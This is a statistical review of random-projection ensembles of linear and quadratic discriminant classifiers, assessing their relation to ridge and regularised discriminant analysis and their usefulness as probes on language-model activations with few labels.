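Each term in the sum lies between 0 and 1 and measures how fully the classifier corrects for the variance in that direction. A small d means little total correction, which corresponds to a large penalty λ. For 100 examples with equal noise at p = 4,096, the equation gives λ of about 4,000 at d = 1, 370 at d = 10, 42 at d = 49, and a little under 1 at d = 96.

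Marzetta and colleagues' formula for large dimensions implies that their estimate is equivalent to ridge, although they had presented it as a "radically different alternative." The formula expresses each weight as 1/(s + λ) plus a second term, and their equation for λ makes the second term vanish. They did notice that averaging the projected covariance matrices without inverting them gives a mixture of Σ̂ and the identity, which is ordinary shrinkage.

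The ensemble matches ridge only approximately at finite size. If all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal, the two give identical weights to directions with sample variance, but the ensemble gives the remaining directions more weight than ridge does, by a factor of (ρ − d)/(ρ − d − 1). With 100 examples, that weight is 2% larger than ridge's at d = 49 and twice as large at d = 96.

Niyazi and colleagues conclude that the ensemble can't be more accurate than ridge LDA with a well-chosen penalty. The ensemble has only one penalty available for each whole number d, while ridge can use any positive value. Their proof assumes Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, but M resembles a ridge inverse because of the random matrices, regardless of how the activations are distributed.

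In simulations with p = 60 and n = 30, Marzetta and colleagues estimated the covariance matrix more accurately with the ensemble than with the Ledoit–Wolf method, which sets the amount of shrinkage automatically. In one setting this held for d between 15 and 22. However, they found that range by comparing the estimates with the true covariance, which is unknown in practice, and they measured the error of the matrix, not of a classifier. The result shows that the Ledoit–Wolf amount of shrinkage was not the best one there, which is compatible with the ensemble being a form of ridge.

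### One projection and many

Suppose that the noise has variance 1 in every direction and the probe knows all the parameters exactly. LDA in a single projection then has accuracy

Φ( (Δ/2) · √(d/p) ).

At p = 4,096 and d = 10, a single random projection shrinks a separation of 3 to 0.15, which gives an accuracy of 53%. The infinite ensemble reaches 93%, the best possible, because its M is (d/p)I and so its weight vector points exactly along the difference between the class means.

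An average of nearly useless classifiers can do this because their errors point in different directions. Each projection's weight vector has a small component along the true difference and a much larger one at right angles to it. The first is about the same every time, and the second is random and averages out. With B projections, the squared cosine of the angle between the averaged weights and the true difference is about

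B / (B + p/d − 1).

B must therefore be well above p/d, which is about 410 here. Durrant and Kabán get the same order of magnitude by asking how many projections are needed for the averaged matrix to have full rank.

Niyazi, Kammoun and colleagues (2024), in *An Asymptotic Study of Discriminant and Vote-Averaging Schemes for Randomly-Projected Linear Discriminants*, extended the analysis to finite ensembles with estimated parameters. The gap between the two classes' average scores is the same for every B. The variance of the score within a class is

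σ²(B) = σ²(1)/B + (1 − 1/B) · σ²(∞),

and σ²(1) is larger than σ²(∞), so accuracy always improves with more projections. The following table applies these formulas at p = 4,096 and Δ = 3, with equal noise and balanced classes.

| Projections (B) | Known parameters, d = 10 | 100 labelled examples, d = 10 | 100 labelled examples, d = 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| 100 | 75% | 56% | 58% |
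| 1,000 | 90% | 61% | 62% |
| 5,000 | 93% | 63% | 63% |
| Infinite | 93% | 63% | 63% |

The last two columns stop at 63% because that is the accuracy of the mean-difference probe. With equal noise and a known covariance, the infinite ensemble is the mean-difference rule, so errors in the class averages limit it in the same way. Having to estimate the covariance as well adds only one factor to the mean-difference formula:

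accuracy ≈ Φ( √(1 − d²/(np)) · Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 4p/n)) ).

With 100 examples this factor is above 0.98 for every permitted d, so d hardly matters. Like ridge, the ensemble corrects the problems caused by the pseudo-inverse and removes the peak in error at n = p. With 4,096 examples, an infinite ensemble is 86% accurate with d at half the rank and 89% accurate at d = 400. The mean-difference probe also gets 89% and needs no projections. On data like these, a finite ensemble only approximates the mean-difference probe and takes more computation, and with 100 projections the approximation is rather poor.

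Durrant and Kabán prove a finite-sample upper bound on the ensemble's error, but it is too loose to be of much use for probes. For balanced classes, the bound can fall below 50% only if Δ² is greater than 4p/n, however well the covariance is estimated. At p = 4,096 and n = 100, the separation Δ must be greater than 12.8, and the formula above predicts almost no errors at that separation.

### When a few directions dominate

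When the noise is equal in all directions, Niyazi and colleagues' 2020 formula favours the smallest d. But if some directions have very large variance unrelated to the label, a good probe gives them almost no weight, and the ensemble can do this only if d is larger than the number of such directions.

Suppose there are k such directions, each with variance V, and ignore errors in the estimated covariance for now. The terms V/(V + λ) for these directions can't add up to more than d. If d is less than k, each term is at most d/k, which forces λ to be at least V(k − d)/d. The penalty therefore grows in proportion to V. Compared with an ordinary direction of variance v, a noisy one receives the relative weight

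(v + λ)/(V + λ) ≥ 1 − d/k.

With k = 5 and d = 3, each noisy direction keeps at least 40% of the weight of an ordinary one, however large V is. If d is greater than k, the noisy directions can account for at most k of the total, so the ordinary directions must supply at least d − k. This requires λ to stay bounded as V grows, so the relative weight of the noisy directions falls towards zero.

This also has a geometric explanation. If d ≤ k, the k noisy directions fill the whole d-dimensional projected space, so LDA cannot avoid them. If d > k, the projected space has d − k dimensions that are free of them, and LDA can put its weight on those.

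How far d should exceed k depends on the rest of the spectrum. Niyazi and colleagues' general formula gives an answer. Let vᵢ be the true variance in direction i and gᵢ the true difference between the class means along it. Find the λ* for which the terms tᵢ = vᵢ/(vᵢ + λ*) add up to d, and write T for the sum of their squares. For balanced classes, the formula simplifies to

accuracy ≈ Φ( √(1 − T/n) · A / (2√(C + 4T/n)) ),

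A = Σᵢ gᵢ²/(vᵢ + λ*),  C = Σᵢ gᵢ²vᵢ/(vᵢ + λ*)².

The T/n in the first factor comes from estimating the covariance, and the 4T/n comes from noise in the class averages. With equal noise, T is d²/p and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

As an example, take 1,000 labelled examples at p = 4,096. Five directions have a standard deviation 100 times that of the others, and the class means differ only along the others, with a separation of 3. The formula gives these accuracies for an infinite ensemble:

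| Dimension after projection (d) | Equivalent penalty (λ*) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,500 | 50% |
| 10 | 760 | 52% |
| 50 | 90 | 63% |
| 100 | 42 | 72% |
| 500 | 7 | 80% |
| 900 | 4 | 79% |

The figures for the smallest d are rough because the formula assumes that d is large. The mean-difference probe is at chance, but it would reach 81% if it left out the five dominant directions. d has to exceed the number of dominant directions, but d = 10 is still far too small. Once d is above k, λ* is roughly (p − k)/(d − k) times the ordinary variance. At d = 10, λ* is so large that errors in the class averages along the five noisy directions still outweigh the signal. For the largest values of d, accuracy falls slightly because the covariance estimate becomes less reliable.

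Here the ensemble clearly outperforms the mean-difference probe, but ridge LDA with a similar penalty would do equally well. If the class means instead differed along one of the high-variance directions, a small d could do well, since the mean-difference probe already works then.

Durrant and Kabán infer from their error bound that d should be larger when the sample is larger or the true variances are more unequal, and that p has little effect on the best d. They also conclude that no simple formula gives the best d, because it depends on unknown properties of the data. Their rule of thumb is to set d to half the rank of Σ̂, which gives 499 in the example above, close to the best value. With very few labels, there may be no good choice of d. For example, 20 labelled examples allow d up to only 16, so an ensemble can't suppress 20 dominant directions.

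### Choosing d and B

Cross-validation is one way to choose d, but it means training many ensembles, each on only part of the labelled data. Niyazi and colleagues' 2020 paper offers a shortcut that estimates the error from the training set alone. For each candidate d, one solves the equation for λ using the sample eigenvalues and then computes two numbers:

Q = ĝᵀ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ĝ,

S = ĝᵀ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ĝ.

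For balanced classes, the estimated accuracy is

Φ( [ (1 − d/n) · Q/2 − 2d/n ] / √S ),

and one picks the d with the highest value. Q measures how far apart the classes look on the training data, which is too optimistic because the same examples determined the weights. The factor 1 − d/n and the subtraction of 2d/n correct for this. The estimate converges to the true accuracy as p, n and d grow together. In a simulation with p = 400 and n = 200, choosing d this way gave an error about 0.4 percentage points above that of the best d.

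The estimate is likely to be less dependable with few labels. With 100 examples, p = 4,096, equal noise, Δ = 3 and d = 49, the two terms in the numerator are about 1.03 and 0.98, so nearly all of the apparent separation is overfitting. The estimated accuracy depends on the small difference between the two terms, so modest errors in Q can change it a lot.

To choose the number of projections, B, the 2024 paper by Niyazi and colleagues suggests first tuning d with 5,000 projections, which approximates an infinite ensemble, and then finding the smallest B whose error is close enough to that benchmark. In one simulated example, 112 projections brought the error within about 2% of the benchmark.

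According to the same paper, a plain average is the best way to combine the B scores when the data are Gaussian and the dimensions are large. Within each class, all the scores have the same mean and variance, and every pair has the same correlation, so no projection carries more information than another. Picking out the projections that look good can therefore only reduce accuracy. This limiting result assumes that d grows along with n and p. At a small fixed d, individual projections can differ more in quality.

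### The cost of training

Durrant and Kabán present speed as an advantage of the ensemble. Projecting n activations takes about npd operations per random matrix, and inverting the projected d × d covariance takes about d³. With p/d projections, the total is roughly np² + pd². Inverting the full p × p covariance for ridge LDA takes about p³, which is far more when n is small.

But ridge LDA does not require that inversion. When n is below p, Σ̂ has at most n − 2 non-zero eigenvalues, and one can compute them and their eigenvectors from an n × n matrix in about n²p operations. At p = 4,096 and n = 100, that is around 40 million operations, compared with 1.7 billion for the ensemble and 69 billion for the full inversion. The same eigenvalues and eigenvectors work for every λ. One can also solve the equation for the λ that matches a given d, which gives a close approximation to the infinite ensemble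 without drawing any random matrices.

Durrant and Kabán also point out that the training data can be collected and stored in projected form. This helps when each machine handles only one projection, but it saves no space overall. With 1,000 projections to 49 dimensions, each activation becomes 49,000 numbers, twelve times as many as it had originally.

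## Theory: choosing projections by estimated error and taking a vote

An ensemble that averages LDA scores over all its random projections ends up close to ridge LDA. The ensemble proposed in *Random-projection ensemble classification* (Cannings and Samworth, 2017) does not. It discards most projections and takes a vote among those with a low estimated error. It can use any classifier in the projected space, including ones with curved boundaries. Its weakness for probes is that it has to use the same few labels to train the classifiers and to choose among them. With 20 labels, 50 useless projections will usually include one that looks at least 75% accurate by chance.

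### The algorithm

1. Draw B₁ groups of random d × p matrices, with B₂ matrices in each group.
2. In every projection, train a base classifier and estimate its error. The base classifier can be LDA, QDA or k-nearest neighbours, which gives a new example the most common label among the k closest training examples.
3. Keep the projection with the lowest estimated error in each group.
4. For a new activation x, compute ν(x), the fraction of the B₁ kept classifiers that assign x to class 1.
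5. Assign x to class 1 if ν(x) is at least α, a threshold learned from the training data.

Cannings and Samworth recommend B₁ = 500 and B₂ = 50, which means training 25,000 classifiers and keeping 500. Their experiments use d between 2 and 10. The manual for their R package, *Random Projection Ensemble Classification* (Cannings and Samworth, 2021), lists the same default B₁ and B₂ for the main function, but the function that handles a single group defaults to 10 projections.

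The ensemble is not a linear probe even when the base classifier is LDA, because each kept classifier votes yes or no instead of giving a score. All 500 weight vectors therefore have to be stored, which is about two million numbers at p = 4,096. ν(x) can be used as the score to compute an AUROC, and α then has no effect. But ν(x) is not a probability, and Cannings and Samworth report in their reply to comments published with the paper that it estimates the probability of class 1 poorly.

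Training also takes a lot of computation. With 100 activations at p = 4,096 and d = 5, the projections alone take about 51 billion operations, more than 1,000 times as many as ridge LDA needs.

### Estimating the error of each projection

For LDA, Cannings and Samworth use the training error, the fraction of training examples the classifier gets wrong. QDA has more parameters and fits its training data more closely, so they use leave-one-out error, the fraction of examples misclassified by a classifier trained on all the others. They also use leave-one-out error for nearest neighbours, because each training example is its own nearest neighbour.

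A third option is to split the sample, and train on one part and count errors on the other. This gives an unbiased estimate of the error for any single projection, but leaves fewer labels for training.

With 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, a classifier that calls everything negative has an error of only 0.6%, so selecting by plain error would favour projections that ignore the positives. The reply describes a weighted version, which counts each error on one class m times when fitting the base classifier, selecting projections and setting the threshold. Here m would be 175, and the choice of projection would depend heavily on how it classifies the ten positives. QDA also needs d to be smaller than the number of examples in the smaller class. Leave-one-out reduces the ten positives to nine, so d can be at most 8.

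### Why the threshold need not be one half

Suppose negatives are twice as common as positives, and the classes are half a standard deviation apart in a typical kept projection. LDA accounts for the class proportions, so it classifies an example as positive only if it lies well to the positive side. With exact parameters, positive examples would get about 13% of the votes on average and negative ones about 5%. A majority vote would therefore classify nearly everything as negative, but a threshold of about 9% would make use of the difference in vote fractions.

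Cannings and Samworth choose the voting threshold α that minimises the ensemble's estimated error on the labelled examples. Because several values usually tie for the minimum, Cannings and Samworth take the midpoint between the smallest and the largest. They estimate the error from votes on the training examples for LDA and from leave-one-out votes for the other two classifiers. In a simulation with QDA, the learned threshold was close to the best one even at n = 50, the smallest sample size they show. In a comment on the paper, Xin Bing and Marten Wegkamp interpret the threshold as a correction for the bias that projection introduces.

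### What the vote can and cannot guarantee

The first theorem describes the effect of adding groups. With the training data fixed, and if the distribution of vote fractions is smooth near α, the expected test error is

err(B₁) = err(∞) + γ/B₁ + smaller terms.

The supplement in the preprint, Cannings and Samworth (2015), *Random-projection ensemble classification*, estimates γ in simulations with 50 training examples. γ was almost always below 1 at p = 100 and below 8 at p = 1,000, so an ensemble with 500 groups is within about 0.2 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively, of an infinite one. In other simulations, raising B₁ improved accuracy more than raising B₂ did.

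The second theorem compares the vote with a single kept projection. Write err* for the lowest error that any classifier could reach. Then

err(ensemble) − err* ≤ [err(one kept projection) − err*] / min(α, 1 − α),

where both errors are averages over the random projections. The proof rests on a simple observation: the ensemble can differ from the best classifier on an example only if at least a fraction α, or 1 − α, of the votes differ from it too. At α = ½, the excess error of the vote is at most twice that of a single kept projection.

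So voting can do only limited harm, but the theorem does not show that it helps. Xiangyu Wang and Chenlei Leng similarly argued in the discussion that the theory doesn't rule out the single best projection beating the ensemble. Voting did help a lot in a simulation in the reply. With 200 examples in 100 dimensions and d = 5, the kept LDA classifiers had an average error of 38%, and their vote had an error of 20%. The lowest possible error was 14%.

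### A bound without p

The third theorem takes selection into account. For any fixed projection A,

err(ensemble) − err* ≤ [ (err(A) − err*) + (2|ε| − ε_A) + (1 − β)^B₂ ] / min(α, 1 − α).

- err(A) is the test error of the base classifier trained in projection A.
- ε measures overfitting. It is the average amount by which the true error of a kept projection exceeds its estimated error, and ε_A is the same difference for A.
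- β is the chance that one random projection has an estimated error within |ε| of the lowest that any projection could achieve.

The last term shrinks as the groups get larger, but ε may grow, because a larger group is more likely to contain a projection whose estimated error is low only by chance.

To make the first term small, Cannings and Samworth assume that some d-dimensional projection A* keeps everything the best classifier needs. In that case, and if the data fit the LDA model with balanced classes, the first term for large n is approximately

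(d/n) · φ(Δ/2) · (Δ/4 + 1/Δ),

where φ is the standard normal density. At Δ = 3, d = 5 and n = 100 this is only 0.7 percentage points. For the overfitting term with LDA they prove that the average of |ε| over training sets is at most

8 √( [(d + 1) log(n + 1) + 3 log 2 + log B₂ + 1] / (2n) ).

Neither expression contains p, which looks promising for activations, but the second bound is too loose to be useful here. For 100 examples, d = 5 and B₂ = 50, it equals 3.3, although an error rate can't be off by more than 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 260,000 labelled examples. Sample splitting gives a tighter bound that holds for any base classifier. With 50 held-out examples, this bound is 0.24, which is still too large for the theorem to guarantee an error below 50%.

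The dimension p can also have an effect through β, as Wang and Leng, Dehan Kong, and a group led by Chengchun Shi noted in the discussion. If the classes differ in only a few coordinates, the chance of drawing a projection that concentrates on them goes to zero as p grows. The reply concedes that β can depend on the training data, and so on n and p, but argues that it need not become small. In the supplement's simulations with n = 50, β was above 0.3 for LDA and usually above 0.05 for the other classifiers, with similar values at p = 100 and p = 1,000.

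These measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. In that simulation both classes have a mean of zero, and LDA did no better than guessing, so the high β for LDA cannot mean that good projections were easy to find. The supplement also measured β against the best of 25,000 sampled projections, but the theorem uses the best of all projections. When p is at least n, some projection lets LDA fit the training labels perfectly, so the lowest possible training error is zero and β is the chance that a random projection has a training error of at most |ε|. At p = 4,096, that chance is likely to be very small unless |ε| is large, and a large |ε| makes the bound useless.

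### What the assumption means for activations

The assumption about A* holds if the label depends on the activation only through d numbers, each a weighted sum of the p coordinates. For example, once those numbers are known, the rest of the activation would add no information about whether a statement is true. Any flat boundary satisfies the assumption with d = 1, so it holds whenever the LDA model does. It can fail for QDA if the classes differ in spread along more than d directions.

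However, the assumption only requires that a good projection exists, and the algorithm has to find one by chance. With equal noise in all 4,096 directions, a random projection to five dimensions has about a one in ten million chance of keeping at least 1% of the squared separation. The chance that any of the 25,000 projections does so is therefore about 0.2%. Keeping 1% would also reduce a separation of 3 to 0.3, for which the best possible accuracy is 56%.

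Cannings and Samworth warn that when p is in the thousands, drawing enough projections to explore the space may take too long, since the number needed to cover it grows exponentially with p. They suggest projections that each select d of the p coordinates. With p = 4,096 and d = 2, there are 8.4 million of these, which a computer could search exhaustively. But this works only if the classes differ in a few individual coordinates, and a model may well represent a feature as a direction spread across many of them.

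For data with millions of dimensions, the reply recommends first reducing them to thousands, either by screening out irrelevant features or by applying a single random projection. Activations already have thousands of dimensions, so this advice doesn't help much.

### How often a useless projection looks good

Suppose a projection has lost all information about the label, so its classifier gets each of 20 labelled examples right with probability one half. The table shows how often such a projection looks good by itself and when the algorithm picks the best of 50, assuming the 50 results are independent.

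| Apparent accuracy on 20 examples | One useless projection | Best of 50 useless projections |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | 5.8% | 95% |
| At least 75% | 2.1% | 65% |
| At least 80% | 0.6% | 26% |
| At least 85% | 0.1% | 6% |

On average, the best of the 50 makes 5.1 errors, an apparent accuracy of about 75%. The same happens in all 500 groups, so the ensemble would consist of 500 worthless classifiers that look accurate. With 100 examples, the best of 50 still looks about 61% accurate.

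These figures assume an unbiased error estimate for each projection. Training error is worse, because LDA in five useless dimensions fits roughly 70% of 20 training examples even before selection. Leave-one-out removes this bias but not the bias from selection, since the left-out example still helps decide which projection to keep. Even with sample splitting, the chosen projection's estimated error is too low. Measuring the ensemble's performance requires labelled examples not used to train it, choose projections or set α.

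Real projections are not all useless, but selecting among them by estimated accuracy can help very little. In the earlier equal-noise case, with Δ = 3, d = 5 and a classifier in each projection that knows the true parameters, the average projection is 52.0% accurate and the truly best of 50 is about 53.5% accurate. Accuracy estimated from 100 examples has a standard error of 5 percentage points, far more than the real differences between projections, so selection raises the average accuracy of the kept projections by only about 0.2 points.

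Selection is more useful if the activations vary in only a few directions. If the signal and nearly all the variance lay in 100 equally noisy directions, the average projection would be about 63% accurate and the best of 50 about 71%. Selecting with 100 labelled examples would gain roughly 5 of those 8 points, and selecting with 20 would gain about 3. The vote can raise accuracy further, but in the equal-noise case with 100 labels, noise in the class averages limits accuracy to 63%.

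Christian Hennig and Cinzia Viroli found cases where the ensemble failed. In one, with 50 examples and 100 skewed variables, of which 10 were informative, all versions had errors close to 50%. Cannings and Samworth replied that taking logarithms first would correct the skew. This worked well when all 100 variables were informative, but when only 10 were, the error fell only to between 46% and 47%. They acknowledged that the method could not retain many of the good projections because the overfitting term was large. Fifty examples is typical for a small probe dataset, and activations have about 40 times as many dimensions as the simulated data.

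### Strong directions, scaling and the choice of d

John Kent asked what happens when the classes differ along a direction of low variance. In his two-dimensional example, half of all random directions keep at least half of the squared separation if the two variables are uncorrelated. Only 5% do if the correlation is 0.99 and the classes differ along the low-variance axis. Cannings and Samworth replied that a group of 50 will usually still contain one such direction, and the chance is 92%. They also tried a correlation of 0.99 between all pairs of 100 variables, and the ensemble's error rose only from 19.7% to 21.6%.

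That test was mild, though, because equal correlation between all variables produces only one dominant direction, which LDA can avoid at d = 5. If activations have more than d dominant directions, all unrelated to the label, nearly every projection will be poor, and choosing the best of 50 won't help much.

Måns Thulin showed that the units of the variables matter. On a dataset of protein levels in mice, he multiplied a random half of the variables by 10 and divided the rest by 10. Depending on which half he multiplied, the error of the LDA ensemble ranged from 10.8% to 38.9%, compared with 19.4% on the original scale. Rescaling changes which variables dominate a random projection, so someone using this method on activations would have to decide whether to standardise each coordinate first. Robert Durrant recommended centring and normalising the data. Cannings and Samworth thought this worth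 investigating but noted that it could also make performance worse.

Thulin also questioned the small values of d. With 200 examples from the mouse data, raising d from 5 to 50 cut the error from 25% to 5.5% for LDA and from 18% to 4.3% for QDA. The data have only 77 dimensions, and plain LDA on all of them had an error of 6.5%, so most of the improvement came from reducing the dimension less. Besides d = 5, he suggested a second default of (n − 2)/2, the rule of thumb that Durrant and Kabán gave for averaged LDA.

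Wicher Bergsma and Haziq Jamil doubted that good classifiers need projection. They applied Gaussian process regression, a smooth regression method with built-in regularisation, to all p dimensions of the eight real datasets in the paper. It had a lower error than the projection ensembles on five of the datasets.

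## Theory: random projections for quadratic discriminants

QDA can use differences in spread and correlation that LDA ignores, but it has to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class. Deb and colleagues run QDA in many random projections and average the scores. They prove that the ensemble's error falls to zero as n grows, even if p grows almost exponentially with n. The result requires the difference between the classes to grow in proportion to p, which is a strong assumption and hard to check for activations.

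### The classifier

In one projection R, every mean and covariance in the QDA formula gives way to its projected version. The log-discriminant becomes

D_R(x) = log(π₁/π₀) − ½ log(det RΣ₁Rᵀ / det RΣ₀Rᵀ) − ½(x − μ₁)ᵀΨ₁(x − μ₁) + ½(x − μ₀)ᵀΨ₀(x − μ₀),

with Ψₖ = Rᵀ(RΣₖRᵀ)⁻¹R for class k. The ensemble draws B random matrices, averages the B values of D_R(x), and assigns x to class 1 if the average is positive. In practice, sample estimates replace the class proportions, means and covariances. Unlike Cannings and Samworth's ensemble, this one keeps every projection and averages scores instead of votes, so it spends no labels on choosing between projections.

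Deb and colleagues use Gaussian or very sparse matrices, but the theorems cover only Gaussian ones. Suppose the classes differ in one of 4,096 coordinates. A Gaussian projection always includes that coordinate but mixes it with all the others. A sparse projection to ten dimensions includes it only 15% of the time, but each row that includes it mixes it with only about 63 others. If a model represents a feature as a direction spread over many coordinates, sparse matrices have no obvious advantage.

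### One covariance matrix per class

QDA can't pool the classes, so it needs enough examples of each one. Even shrinkage can fail when a class is very small. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026), which classifies texts from language-model embeddings, pools the classes before applying Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage because shrinking each class separately fails with two examples per class. The Ledoit–Wolf method sets the amount of shrinkage by how much the individual examples' contributions to the covariance estimate vary. Two examples differ from their mean by equal and opposite amounts, so their contributions are identical and the method applies no shrinkage.

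Projection makes the small class's matrix invertible, but the inverse can still be badly wrong. For Gaussian data, the inverse of an estimated d × d covariance is too large on average by a factor of

(nₖ − 1)/(nₖ − d − 2),

where nₖ is the number of examples in class k. The factor is 1.13 for 100 examples and d = 10. For ten examples, the largest d for which the average over projections converges is 7, and the factor is then 9. The classifier therefore greatly overstates how far a new activation lies from the rare class. If the two classes were in fact identical, with 10 and 1,750 training examples, the average score would be about −29 before the class proportions even entered, and nearly every activation would count as negative. A constant shift like this doesn't affect AUROC, but the noise in the estimated inverse does.

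### A large ensemble resembles regularised QDA

As B grows, the average of Ψₖ approaches the matrix M from the LDA ensemble, calculated from class k's covariance alone. Niyazi and colleagues' result therefore applies to each class separately. For large d, the average acts like (Σ̂ₖ + λₖI)⁻¹, where d and the eigenvalues sᵢ of Σ̂ₖ determine the penalty λₖ as before.

The determinant term follows from the same matrix, because the derivative of the average log-determinant with respect to sᵢ is the weight that M gives to direction i. Integrating 1/(sᵢ + λₖ) gives

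average of log det(RΣ̂ₖRᵀ) ≈ log det(I + Σ̂ₖ/λₖ) + d log λₖ + constant,

and the constant is the same for both classes, so it cancels.

The quadratic ensemble is therefore close to a regularised QDA that adds a ridge penalty to each class's covariance, though the match is only approximate at d = 10. In the ensemble, d sets both penalties at once, while regularised QDA can set them directly. *A Large Dimensional Study of Regularized Discriminant Analysis* (Elkhalil, Kammoun and colleagues, 2017) derives the error of regularised QDA when p and the class sizes grow in fixed proportion, and uses the result to tune the penalty.

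Another option is to learn the projection. *Multi-Group Quadratic Discriminant Analysis via Projection* (2026) uses convex optimisation to find directions suited to each class's covariance, then applies a quadratic rule to the projected data.

### KL divergence and the four assumptions

The theorems measure the difference between the classes by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over examples from one class, of the logarithm of how much more probable that class makes the example than the other class does. For Gaussian classes,

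KL(1‖0) = ½ [ tr(Σ₀⁻¹Σ₁) − p + (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) + log(det Σ₀ / det Σ₁) ].

The KL divergence is zero only if the classes have identical distributions, and swapping the classes generally changes its value. If the covariances are equal, it is Δ²/2 in both directions. QDA's score is a log-ratio of probabilities, so its average, leaving out the class-proportion term, is KL(1‖0) on examples from class 1 and −KL(0‖1) on those from class 0.

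Deb and colleagues make four assumptions:

- **A1, means.** The squared length of each class mean grows no faster than p. This holds if every coordinate of the mean stays bounded.
- **A2, covariances.** In each class, all but a vanishing fraction of the eigenvalues equal the smallest one. The largest eigenvalue grows more slowly than p, and the sum of the exceptional ones grows more slowly than p/log p.
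- **A3, separation.** The KL divergence in both directions is at least ν₀p for some constant ν₀ > 0.
- **A4, sample sizes.** The ratio of the class sizes settles at a constant. The projected dimension d grows without bound, but no faster than log p and more slowly than the smallest class.

Under A2, noise is equal in nearly all directions, and the few strong directions hold a vanishing share of the total variance. Activations don't fit this assumption because their variance is far from uniform. A4 allows a class ratio as extreme as 1 to 175, provided it stays fixed while both classes grow. The problem for a probe with ten positives is that its smallest class is not much larger than d.

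### The three theorems

Theorem 1 is about ordinary QDA with known parameters. Under A1 and A2, the score of an example from class 1, divided by p, gets arbitrarily close to KL(1‖0)/p as p grows. If A3 also holds, the error goes to zero. In the proof, A3 makes the mean score at least of order p, while A1 and A2 keep the variance below order p². Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the probability that the score has the wrong sign by its variance divided by its squared mean, and this ratio goes to zero.

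Theorem 2 replaces QDA with the ensemble, still with known parameters. For fixed p, the average over projections converges as B grows. Write D_∞ for its limit. For an example from class 1, with probability tending to one,

D_∞(x)/d ≥ KL(1‖0)/p,

up to an error that becomes negligible. The corresponding result holds for class 0. Under A3, the ensemble's error therefore goes to zero as B and then p go to infinity.

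Theorem 3 adds assumption A4 and uses estimated parameters. The error again goes to zero as B grows first, followed by n and p. The theorem doesn't directly limit p relative to n. If log p grows more slowly than n, d can be of order log p (about 8.3 for p = 4,096) and still be much smaller than the size of the smallest class.

This is compatible with Fan and Fan's result on noisy class averages. The noise still adds about p/nₖ to each squared distance, but under A3 the difference between the classes also grows like p, so the noise becomes negligible once nₖ is large, whatever the value of p.

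The theorems say nothing about how fast the error falls or how many projections are enough.

### What the loss of scale costs

QDA's score is of order p under A3, but Theorem 2 guarantees only a score of order d for the ensemble. The noise in the score may shrink as well, so this difference doesn't imply a loss of discriminative power, although Deb and colleagues interpret it as one.

The case of equal noise in all directions shows this exactly, even if the two classes have different noise levels. Ψₖ then averages to d/p times the inverse covariance, and the log-determinants differ by d/p times their original difference. Apart from the class proportions, the infinite ensemble's score is therefore QDA's score multiplied by d/p. Scaling by a positive number changes neither the signs nor the order of the scores, so with known parameters and balanced classes, the ensemble is exactly as accurate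 as QDA.

However, the term log(π₁/π₀) doesn't shrink, which can be a serious problem when the classes are unequal in size. With p = 4,096, d = 10, equal covariances and Δ = 3, the two classes' scores average +0.011 and −0.011 before this term is added, with a standard deviation of 0.007. If 60% of examples are negative, this term subtracts 0.405 from every score, and the classifier labels everything negative. The same would happen at Δ = 12.8, where the averages are +0.2 and −0.2.

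Theorem 2 avoids this by letting d grow until the fixed term no longer matters. With a KL divergence of 0.02p and a 60:40 split, d has to exceed 20, the natural logarithm of about 500 million. A practical remedy is to drop the term and choose the threshold on labelled data, which doesn't change AUROC.

### Which differences the theorems cover

Deb and colleagues argue that their method can detect classes that differ in any form, and not only in summary measures such as the means or total variances. Their assumptions don't support so broad a claim. Under A2, nearly all the eigenvalues of Σ₀ equal some number γ₀, and nearly all those of Σ₁ equal some γ₁. The exceptional directions contribute less than order p to the KL divergence, so with c = γ₁/γ₀,

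2KL(1‖0) = p(c − 1 − log c) + (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) + smaller terms.

A3 can therefore hold only if the means are very far apart or the two classes have different noise levels. The theorems do not cover classes that differ only in their correlations, though such classes are an important reason to use QDA.

One of the paper's examples also falls outside the assumptions. If we leave out one strong direction per class, the two classes have equal means. Class 0 has variance 2 in the first half of the coordinates and 1 in the second half, and class 1 has the reverse. Half of the eigenvalues therefore differ from the smallest one, which A2 doesn't allow. At p = 4,096 the KL divergence is 512, so QDA with known parameters would make almost no errors. After a projection to d = 10 dimensions, the divergence is only about 0.003, because each projected coordinate mixes both halves and the two classes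 look almost the same. If the ensemble kept a fraction d/p of the original divergence, it would be 1.25.

An infinite ensemble with exact parameters could still tell these classes apart, since averaging would remove nearly all the noise. With 200 projections, accuracy would be about 70%. If the parameters were estimated from 100 examples per class, the chance difference between the two estimated means would produce noise about eight times as large as the signal, and even an infinite ensemble would be only about 55% accurate.

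The ensemble detects correlations more easily when they create directions with very large variance. At d = 10, the equivalent penalty λₖ is about 400 times the ordinary variance, so the ensemble treats most directions almost alike but can still respond to those with much larger variance. This may be why it did well in some simulations where only the correlations differed, although those simulations don't satisfy A2 either.

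### How strong the separation assumption is

With identity covariances, a KL divergence of ν₀p gives a separation of Δ = √(2ν₀p). The table uses ν₀ = 0.02, the lowest ratio in Deb and colleagues' simulations.

| Dimension (p) | KL divergence | Separation (Δ) | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 13% |
| 512 | 10 | 4.5 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 20 | 6.4 | 0.07% |
| 4,096 | 82 | 12.8 | less than 1 in 10 billion |

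For comparison, Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.952 for one activation probe. When a probe's scores are Gaussian in each class, AUROC = Φ(Δ/√2), where Δ is the separation along the probe's direction. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) uses this standard formula and reports that activations projected onto probe directions were mostly close to Gaussian. By this formula, an AUROC of 0.952 corresponds to a separation of about 2.4 and, if the covariances are equal, a KL divergence of 2.8. At p = 4,096, that divergence is 0.07% of p, about a thirtieth of the figure in the table.

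The difference matters a lot when labels are few. With 100 balanced training examples and equal noise, an ordinary mean-difference probe would make about three errors in a million at a separation of 12.8, but would be 58% accurate at 2.4. If activations satisfied A3 with ν₀ = 0.02 through their class means, there would be little need for an ensemble.

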